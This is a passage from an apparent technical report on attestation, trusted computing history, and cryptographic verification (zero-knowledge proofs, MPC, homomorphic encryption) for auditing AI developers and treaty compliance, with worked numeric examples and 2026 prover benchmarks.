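Schoen's remedy was a feature called owner override. It would let a computer's owner, while physically present, make the machine sign an attestation report that didn't match its real software. The owner would choose which operating system, programs and drivers the report showed. The feature would require the owner's credentials, so neither a virus nor an employee on a company PC could use it. Outsiders could still detect changes that the owner didn't know about, but not changes the owner wanted to hide.

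| Who relies on the report | Who might have changed the software | Does the report still help with owner override? |
|---|---|---|
| A PC's owner | A virus | Yes |
| A company checking its staff's PCs | An employee | Yes |
| A bank checking a customer's browser | The PC's owner | No |
| A developer sending a weight key to a rented server | The cloud company that owns the server | No |
| An auditor checking a developer's own data centre | The developer | No |
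| A treaty inspector | The state that controls the data centre | No |

Suppose an auditor puts the odds at 4 to 1 that a developer has left the weapons filter on. She then receives a report showing the approved software, and should revise the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(approved report | filter on) / P(approved report | filter off)

If a cheating developer has a 1% chance of producing a false report, the report raises the odds from 4:1 to 400:1 (4 × 1 / 0.01). With owner override, a cheating developer can always produce one, so the odds stay at 4:1 and the auditor learns nothing about the filter.

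Schoen acknowledged that owner override would disappoint developers who wanted "to trust remote computers even while distrusting their owners". In 2003 the main examples were preventing cheating in online games and protecting volunteer computing projects from dishonest participants, and losing these seemed a small sacrifice for protecting competition. Audits and treaties also depend on being able to trust a computer without trusting its owner, so owner override would make attestation useless for them.

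Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the Trusted Computing Group's industry members had so far resisted owner override. The legal scholar Stefan Bechtold, in comments published by Stanford CIS (2003), compared it with a law against using attestation to shut out competitors. He wasn't sure which was better, and suspected that lawyers would prefer the law and technologists the override. For AI hardware, only the legal approach is compatible with audits, because it restricts what outsiders may demand and leaves attestation reports truthful.

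Cory Doctorow's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Boing Boing, 2012) separates two ways of using a TPM. In "lockdown", the chip comes with a list of signing keys, and the computer won't start software signed with any other key. In "certainty", the owner decides which keys to trust. An AI chip could similarly let its owner run any software while truthfully reporting which software it ran. This would be enough for an audit and would take less control from the owner than a chip that refuses to run unapproved programs. Schoen's worry about pressure would remain, since a regulator could still penalize an owner for running anything unapproved.

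### The designers' replies

The TPM's defenders thought its critics had misunderstood it. David Safford of IBM Research, giving his personal views, replied to them in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM* (2002). Anderson's original FAQ had described the TPM as taking charge of a PC at startup. Safford pointed out that the chip only answers requests and cannot execute or block anything. He also said that the lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers in Anderson's account did not exist. Safford was right about the chip, and Anderson called it a passive monitor in his 2003 revision, although he still expected the operating system to check such lists.

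Safford thought copy protection was "stupid", and said the TPM was poorly suited to it. Its designers wanted to protect users' keys and files from attacks by outside software. They had not tried to make the chip resist its owner, who could, for example, attack it by measuring its power use. IBM had not recorded its chips' endorsement keys, the unique keys that would let an outsider confirm that a TPM was genuine, because no customer had asked it to.

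This answers fears about the TPM of 2002 well, but it is weaker against fears about attestation in general. Safford compared trusted computing to encryption, which is valuable even though terrorists can use it. But Schoen's complaint was that attestation gives outsiders a new power over owners. Safford also said that he was defending only the TPM and that Palladium would need a separate defense.

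### Direct anonymous attestation

The designers had a much better answer on privacy. If a TPM signed every report with its endorsement key, websites could match the reports and follow one computer across the internet. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes two alternatives. Every TPM could share one key, but then a single extracted copy would let anyone impersonate a TPM. Or a trusted company could check the endorsement key and certify a temporary key for each use. The Trusted Computing Group tried this first, but the company had to take part in every transaction and could reveal which computer held each temporary key.

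Direct anonymous attestation, which Camenisch invented with Ernie Brickell and Liqun Chen, removes the company from these transactions:

1. The TPM creates a secret number, f, and an issuer certifies it without learning what it is.
2. When a verifier asks for proof, the TPM proves mathematically that it holds a certified secret, without revealing the secret or the certificate.
3. The TPM also sends a value N = ζ<sup>f</sup>, calculated in a mathematical group where nobody can practically work backwards from N to f. It proves that it used the same f.
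4. The verifier calculates the same value for every stolen secret it knows of, and rejects the TPM if one matches.

The choice of ζ determines which of a TPM's reports can be linked. If the TPM picks a new random ζ each time, nobody can connect two of its reports. If ζ is derived from the verifier's name, the TPM always sends the same N to that verifier and different values to others. In a toy version that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, a TPM with f = 6 might send 2<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 18 on every visit to a bank whose ζ is 2, and 3<sup>6</sup> mod 23 = 16 to a shop whose ζ is 3. The bank would recognize a returning computer but couldn't match it to the shop's customer.

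The group adopted the method for version 1.2 of the TPM. However, malicious software on the PC can remove the anonymity by adding an identifier to every message, and a verifier can recognize a stolen secret only if the thief publishes it or uses it too often. The method also does not resolve the question of owner control, because the bank can still learn from an anonymous report which browser the customer is using.

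AI verification mostly requires less anonymity, because export authorities and treaty inspectors need to know exactly which chip is responding and where it is. The version based on the verifier's name could still be of some use to an auditor. It would show her if one chip was responding for ten servers, without letting her and other auditors track the chip by comparing records.

### What shipped

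Microsoft's larger plan mostly failed. Microsoft (2003) said in July that Longhorn, the next version of Windows, would include the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. The following May, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft had dropped it. Microsoft denied this, and *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (Fisher, 2004) found that the company was reworking the design after feedback from partners and potential customers. Software and hardware companies had balked at rewriting their applications, according to BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005). Microsoft then postponed most of the project and kept what IT World Canada called "a sliver" for Longhorn, which it released as Windows Vista.

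| Planned feature | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolated memory | Vista left it out. Processor makers later sold stronger isolation in the form of TEEs |
| Protected keyboard and screen | Vista left it out |
| Sealed storage | It survived in BitLocker, Vista's disk encryption, which can use the TPM to withhold the disk's key if the boot software has changed |
| Remote attestation | TPMs could sign reports, but media companies did not come to rely on them |

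TPMs therefore came to be used mainly to protect keys and detect tampering, much as Safford had predicted. In a postscript to his essay, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" as a way of enforcing copy protection. As of 2015 he considered it harmless and saw no reason to keep it out of a computer. He reversed this in 2022, saying the newer TPM 2.0 did support remote attestation and could support copy protection. By then Microsoft required a TPM 2.0 for Windows 11. Stallman's evidence of actual harm, however, comes from phones.

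### Phones and browsers

Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether an Android phone is running an official version of the operating system. Stallman reports that, because of this check, some banking apps won't run on GrapheneOS, a modified Android with less proprietary software. This resembles Schoen's example of the bank and the browser, and the customer can't get around it by making the phone appear to run an official version.

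In 2023 Google engineers proposed something similar for the web, called Web Environment Integrity. A website would ask the visitor's browser for a token signed by an attester, such as the maker of the device's operating system, and use it to judge whether the visitor's software was genuine. Google presented this as a way to detect bots and advertising fraud. To stop websites from excluding everyone without a token, the engineers considered withholding tokens from a small share of visits at random, even on approved devices.

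The makers of the Firefox, Brave and Vivaldi browsers opposed the proposal, and critics warned that it would let large companies decide which browsers people could use. Google dropped it that November and turned to a narrower tool for media inside Android apps. Two months later, Doctorow (2024) returned to Palladium and owner override in *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby*, which criticized security systems that treat a computer's owner as an attacker.

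### Lessons that the record supports

Attestation spread slowly when software companies had to rewrite their products for it. Microsoft said it changed Palladium for this reason, and the need for intensive rewriting later held back Intel's SGX enclaves too. This is less of a problem for AI hardware, because confidential virtual machines run existing software and a few serving programs handle much of the work in AI data centres. The obstacle that stopped Palladium therefore probably won't prevent the use of attestation for AI.

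A voluntary check can become compulsory in practice once a powerful company insists on it. Schoen (2003) made this point in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* about Intel's promise that owners could choose whether to turn on its new security features. This has happened with banking apps on Android, and NVIDIA's monitoring software went from optional to required for some customers within a year. Data-centre operators are better placed than phone users to resist, because they are few, buy in bulk and employ lawyers. But they have few other suppliers of advanced chips, which may limit their bargaining power.

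A chip designed to protect its owner is poorly suited to policing that owner. Safford said this openly about the TPM, and the makers of today's TEEs say much the same when they exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Tampering is easier to check for in data centres than in homes, because inspectors can visit a data centre but could never have inspected millions of home PCs. The history supports using attestation alongside physical inspection, and gives no reason to expect attestation alone to work against an owner who wants to cheat.

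Features that helped owners also lasted longer than features that helped outsiders. BitLocker gave owners a reason to use the TPM because it protects the files on a stolen laptop. One product's history is limited evidence, but it fits the commercial argument for building audits on hardware that developers already want for protecting weights. A PC's owner could use BitLocker without ever sending a report to anyone, whereas key release requires remote attestation from the start, so the means of checking the owner will be in place as soon as weight protection is.

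### Lessons that commentators assert

The evidence is mixed on whether public opposition stops such schemes, as campaigners often assume. Google withdrew its web proposal within months of the objections, and Anderson thinks the reaction to the Pentium serial number made Intel pause. The documented reason for stopping Palladium was the cost of rewriting software, and nobody has shown how much the protests contributed. Home users would notice a change to data-centre chips much less than a change to their own PCs, so opposition is more likely to come from cloud companies and foreign governments, as China's questions about backdoors in NVIDIA's chips suggest.

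Anderson and Stallman both expected attestation to lead to remote censorship. Neither gives an example of a government using TPMs to delete documents, and Stallman's own 2015 postscript describes only innocent uses. The prediction could still come true, but more than a decade of TPMs on PCs did not confirm it. An operating licence for AI chips would be designed to let someone else stop the machine, so the concern about remote control there doesn't depend on a prediction. Such a licence would be fairly similar to the button Anderson joked about, which turns off a country's PCs.

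Supporters of AI verification may answer that far more is at stake now, because treaty designers want to prevent catastrophes rather than protect film sales. If they are right about the danger, society should accept a larger loss of owner control than it did for films. But the hardware still may not work, and whoever controls it may use it for other purposes. The Clipper chip's backers also appealed to public safety, and their chip failed partly because users could defeat it.

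In the 2000s, large companies wanted proof from individuals about their home PCs, but Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes cloud customers who expect continuous proof from the companies running their workloads. A hospital that asks a cloud company for a report is holding a much more powerful organization accountable, so Schoen's case for letting the owner lie is weak here. His case is stronger when a government asks a small cloud company for the same report and can shut it down for refusing.

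The Trusted Computing Group also warns that a false attestation failure could lead an operator to scrap hardware worth millions of dollars, and that a very large AI computer may stand idle if too many of its parts fail the check. These problems hardly arose with PCs. Operators who have never objected to attestation on principle may still resist it if machines that have not been tampered with often fail.

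## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation compared with trusted hardware

An auditor who relies on attestation has to trust a chip that the developer may own. Cryptography can replace some of that trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that model M produced a particular answer without revealing M's weights, and it doesn't matter to the auditor which chip ran the model. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several computers run a model together without any of them holding the model's weights. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data that it can't decrypt. All three have far more overhead than trusted hardware, though the overhead of proofs fell substantially in 2026.

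### How a proof of inference works

To prove its answers to the hospital, the developer would go through these steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to M's weights. Like a hash, this is a short fingerprint that it can't later match to other weights.
2. It converts M to whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary serving software uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the number of requests a GPU handles together, and a proof needs one exact answer.
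3. It turns the model's calculation into equations. A matrix multiplication becomes many sums of products. For functions that are awkward to write this way, the developer fixes a table of valid inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used is in the table.
4. It runs the model on the hospital's prompt and generates a proof that all the equations hold.
5. The hospital checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

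Most provers for large models handle the sums with a method called sumcheck, according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. It lets the hospital confirm a long sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that the weights 3, 1, 4, 2 and the inputs 2, 5, 1, 3, multiplied pair by pair, add up to 21. The two sides can halve each list by blending its second half into its first:

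new entry = first-half entry + r × (second-half entry − first-half entry)

The developer sends a formula for the sum of products of the blended lists, s(r) = 11 + 2r − 3r<sup>2</sup>. When r is 0, the blended lists are the first halves, and when r is 1, they are the second halves, so s(0) + s(1) must equal the claimed total. The hospital confirms that s(0) + s(1) = 11 + 10 = 21 and then picks r at random. If it picks 2, the developer has to show that the blended lists give s(2) = 3, and the process repeats.

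| Stage | Weights | Inputs | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2, 5, 1, 3 | 21 |
| After blending with r = 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 1 | 3 |
| After blending with r = 2 again | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Only one weight value is left at the end, and the developer uses the commitment to prove that it follows from the published weights. A developer who claimed a total of 22 would have to send a false formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of r, and real systems choose r from an enormous range, so the check almost always catches a false claim. A list of 4,096 entries takes only 12 rounds.

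In practice, the developer derives the random choices from a hash of the earlier messages, so it can make the proof alone and anyone can check it later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer also masks its messages with random values so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

Unlike an attestation report, which describes a machine, a zero-knowledge proof that passes verification shows that a text is model M's output for a given prompt, wherever the developer computed it. A relayed connection or a forged chip report can't make any other text pass.

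### What proofs cost in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype that they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are used for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens a second. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), from the same month, describes a system that proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. The company Attestable had announced similar speeds in August but, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, labels them alpha results.

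| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | About 110 | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Attestable (company's figures) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 53 | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |

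Checking a FlashProve or Sable proof takes about 20 seconds on one processor core and needs no GPU.

FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Solberg gives an overhead of 41 to 50 times for proving with Sable, but the baseline is Sable's own serving software. Against a standard 8-bit version of the model, the overhead is about 90 times, similar to FlashProve's. By contrast, *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4–8% loss of throughput from confidential computing on an H100.

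Proofs used to be much slower. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, although a newer GPU explains part of the difference. Another earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Proofs now slow inference by a little under two orders of magnitude, whereas Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that they slow it by several.

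### What the new provers leave out

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which many patients' notes would exceed. It also assumes that the model always picks its highest-scoring next token, while most services choose partly at random. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point serving, none of which matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest developer would therefore fail the strict check unless it served the whole-number model to customers. A looser scoring rule accepts some deviations but gives the hospital less assurance.

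Sable covers random sampling and contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. Its whole-number model is reasonably fast for serving customers, generating text at 79% of the rate of an 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once. But its top-ranked token differs from the original model's at 13.7% of positions, and it scores 1.4 percentage points lower on MMLU. The auditor should therefore test the whole-number version, just as she should test a quantized model in the form the hospital will use.

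Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve was designed to keep weights secret, but it doesn't hide the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes to generate might leak information about the weights.

### Proving test results and training

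The idea of proving a whole evaluation is a few years old. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed combining proofs of a model's answers into a checkable statement of its test score. Suppose the auditor has 500 questions about weapons, and each question with its answer fills FlashProve's 1,024-token limit:

- tokens to prove: 500 × 1,024 = 512,000
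- proving time on one H100: 512,000 ÷ 110 ≈ 4,650 seconds, or about 78 minutes
- total size of the proofs: 500 × 18.8 MB ≈ 9.4 GB

That is practical for an audit, but the developer has to run the model on the questions and can therefore read them. An attested evaluation hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor, as long as the hardware's security isn't broken.

Training is much harder to prove. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, which proves a single step of fine-tuning with a small adapter. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving each step took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At that ratio, proving a 30-day training run on the same machines would take about 82 years.

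In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves that a saved model reaches a claimed objective value on inputs the auditor picks, rather than proving every training step, so the amount of proving work doesn't depend on how long training took. Proving the covered operations for 512 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, though this figure is the sum of separate benchmarks, not the time for one complete run. Such a proof shows an auditor how well training worked, but it wouldn't show a treaty inspector how much computation the training used.

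### Splitting a model between two companies

MPC hides a secret by splitting it into pieces that look random. In the simplest version, called additive secret sharing, the pieces add up to the secret. Suppose all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 107 becomes 7. The developer splits the weight 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, and sends one piece to each of two cloud companies. The hospital does the same with its input, 5, splitting it into 81 and 24. Company A can't learn the weight from 62, because company B's piece could be any number from 0 to 99.

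To add the weight and the input, each company adds its own pieces. A gets 62 + 81 = 143 and keeps the last two digits, 43, while B gets 45 + 24 = 69. Together they have 43 + 69 = 112, and dropping the first digit gives 12, which equals 7 + 5.

Multiplication is harder because each company would need the other's pieces. The usual solution is to prepare two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c, and split all three in the same way:

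| Value | Company A's piece | Company B's piece | Secret value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| Input x | 81 | 24 | 5 |
| Random number a | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Random number b | 91 | 11 | 2 |
| Product c = a × b | 37 | 69 | 6 |

The companies exchange enough to work out w − a = 4 and x − b = 3. These differences reveal nothing about w and x, because a and b are random and the companies use them only once. The product is then

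w × x = c + 4b + 3a + 4 × 3

Each company calculates its share of the right-hand side, and only A adds the final 12:

- A: 37 + 4 × 91 + 3 × 50 + 12 = 563, so it keeps 63
- B: 69 + 4 × 11 + 3 × 53 = 272, so it keeps 72

The hospital adds 63 and 72 to get 135 and keeps the last two digits, 35, which is 7 × 5. Neither company has seen the weight, the input or the answer.

Most of the delay comes from the exchanges between the companies. Suppose a model has 32 layers and each needs 50 exchanges, for a total of 1,600 per generated token. If an exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds within one building, the exchanges add 0.16 seconds per token. If the servers are in different countries and an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, they add 80 seconds. But distance and separate ownership make it difficult for one thief to get both halves.

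Published systems are still far from running frontier models. *FuseFSS* (2026) runs language models on two servers, each with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU, and gives them fresh one-time keys for every run. For a 128-token input, it reports the traffic between the servers and the key size in gigabytes. An older system, PUMA, can run the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in five minutes, according to its paper's title.

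### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The hospital encrypts its notes in a form that allows arithmetic, so the server can add or multiply the ciphertexts of 5 and 7 to get a ciphertext of 12 or 35, which only the hospital can decrypt. Each operation adds a little noise, and the server must periodically run a slow procedure to clear it. The ciphertexts are also large. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a ciphertext holding 32,768 numbers can take up about 29 MB, compared with about 65 KB for the unencrypted numbers. On eight RTX 5090 GPUs, *TurboFHE* (2026) took 8.1 seconds to run BERT-Base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. Researchers have also implemented the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but with short inputs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) used 128 tokens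 on one H100, and *MOAI* (2026) used eight tokens.

### Proving an answer and hiding the weights

The four approaches protect different things from different people:

| Approach | What users have to trust | What stays secret, and from whom | Cost | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | The chip vendor, its firmware and anyone with physical access | Weights and prompts, from the operator | A few percent | Theft protection, privacy and safety claims |
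| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the checking software and the published commitment | Weights, from users and auditors | About 70 to 95 times the GPU time | Safety claims |
| MPC | That the companies don't pool their pieces | Weights and prompts, from each company | Constant traffic between servers | Theft protection and privacy |
| Homomorphic encryption | The cryptography and whoever holds the decryption key | Prompts, and weights if the developer encrypts them too, from the operator | Seconds on eight GPUs for a small model | Privacy, and possibly theft protection |

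A zero-knowledge proof can support a safety claim even if the developer built the chip. But "zero-knowledge" refers only to what the proof's recipients can learn. The computer that generates the proof needs the unencrypted weights, so anyone who breaks into it can copy them.

With MPC, by contrast, a thief who breaks into one cloud company gets only random-looking numbers, but the hospital has no assurance that the companies did the work correctly. If company B added 1 to its final piece, the hospital would get 36 and couldn't tell. The security claim in *FuseFSS* assumes that both servers follow the protocol. Stronger protocols attach a secret check value to each piece so the parties can detect a change. Even these show only that the companies computed correctly with the pieces they received. To link the pieces to the model the auditor tested, the developer would also need a commitment to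 that model's weights.

Homomorphic encryption doesn't by itself show that the server ran the right model either. It can keep the hospital's notes private while the server holds unencrypted weights, but then the operator can steal the model. If the developer encrypts the weights too, someone has to hold the key that decrypts the result. The developer could use that key to decrypt the hospital's notes, and the hospital could use it to decrypt the weights if it obtained a copy of them. They could split the key, but they would then need MPC to decrypt each answer.

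Trusted hardware is the only one of the four approaches that now serves both aims at a price a commercial service could pay, but one successful attack on the chip can defeat both.

### What none of them can show

Cryptographic methods share two limits with attestation. First, they don't rule out harmful answers. A harmful answer can have a valid proof, and MPC or homomorphic encryption would also compute it correctly. In principle, a developer could also commit to its safety filter and prove that each response had passed it, but FlashProve and Sable prove only the language model's computation. Second, none of these methods reveals undeclared computation elsewhere.

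Replacing trusted hardware with cryptography still requires trusting software. FlashProve uses Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the security of its protocol. The fast software that people would use has no such proof, although it agreed with the verified checker on every test. FlashProve also doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

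### Combining proofs with hardware

Proving every response would take far too much computation for a busy service, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7 to 9% to its GPU time. The hospital's server could run in a TEE as before, to keep administrators away from the weights and apply the filter to every response. The auditor would pick past responses at random and ask the developer for proofs. A developer that had forged its attestation reports and served a cheaper model usually couldn't provide them.

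Random checks of a developer's responses would work like treaty inspections. If the developer used another model for 1% of responses, 300 checks would probably expose it. At one proof per thousand responses, completing those checks would take 300,000 responses. The proofs would deter routine substitution but would probably miss a brief one, since a single altered response would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being checked.

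The auditor must choose the sample only after the developer has fixed its answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a cheating developer who sees the sample early and keeps changing false records until the sample misses them. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The auditor must also treat a refusal to provide a proof as a failure. The proving software handles the unencrypted weights, so it would also have to run inside a TEE to keep the audit from creating a new opportunity to steal them.

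To check a single response from Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong divided the run into 163 parts and proved five of them: the two that connect to the prompt and the answer, and three chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a server with two terabytes of memory and no GPUs. If one of the other 161 parts were false, the random sample would have a 3/161 chance (about 1.9%) of including it. Catching the same fault with 95% probability would take 160 separate audits. Their proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they don't suit a developer that wants to keep its weights secret.

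*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that checks only a sampled path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove it. The method relies on weaker assumptions. Each proof also reveals the weights along the path, so the method would suit a cloud company running an open-weight model better than a laboratory that keeps its weights secret.

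*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, would let developers keep their ordinary floating-point software. The developer records the computation and later proves randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a developer can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering both limits to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The default could expose a developer that used a smaller model for a whole request, but it is much too loose for checking a patient's dose, where a single changed token could turn 5 milligrams into 50.

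*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes using privacy methods for verification as well. If a server can't read its requests, its operator can't distinguish test questions from real requests and so can't run the computation correctly only on the tests. A service that already uses MPC or homomorphic encryption could therefore check the server's work by mixing in questions with known answers, but the privacy method itself would still have a large overhead.

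### Which approach suits which use now

Trusted hardware with key release is the practical choice for protecting the weights of a large model. Secret sharing can strengthen it, because only the decryption key has to be split, and the key is tiny compared with the model. If two organizations ran independent key servers, an arrangement like the one Anthropic has considered, each could hold one piece of the key and send it separately to the loader.

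Zero-knowledge proofs suit audits in which the auditor distrusts the developer, the developer owns the hardware and the questions needn't stay secret. An auditor with secret questions is better off with an attested evaluation. Proofs could also settle a dispute over one important answer, if the developer serves a model whose outputs it can prove. They aren't ready to accompany every response. According to its repository, FlashProve is an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

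For private chat with a large model, TEEs are much more practical than MPC or homomorphic encryption. The cryptographic methods make more sense for small models and users who can tolerate delays. A hospital that couldn't accept the risk of a physical attack on the server might be willing to wait several seconds for a small classifier to sort encrypted records.

Proofs are attractive for treaties because neither state has to trust the other's chips, and an inspector can check them without receiving the weights. They could already cover a sample of declared inference on models that suit the proof systems. Repeating the computation takes much less computing power than proving it, but both states have to agree on isolated computers that can handle the weights. Proofs are still far too slow for verifying limits on training, so inspectors would have to rely on recomputation, network taps and visits.
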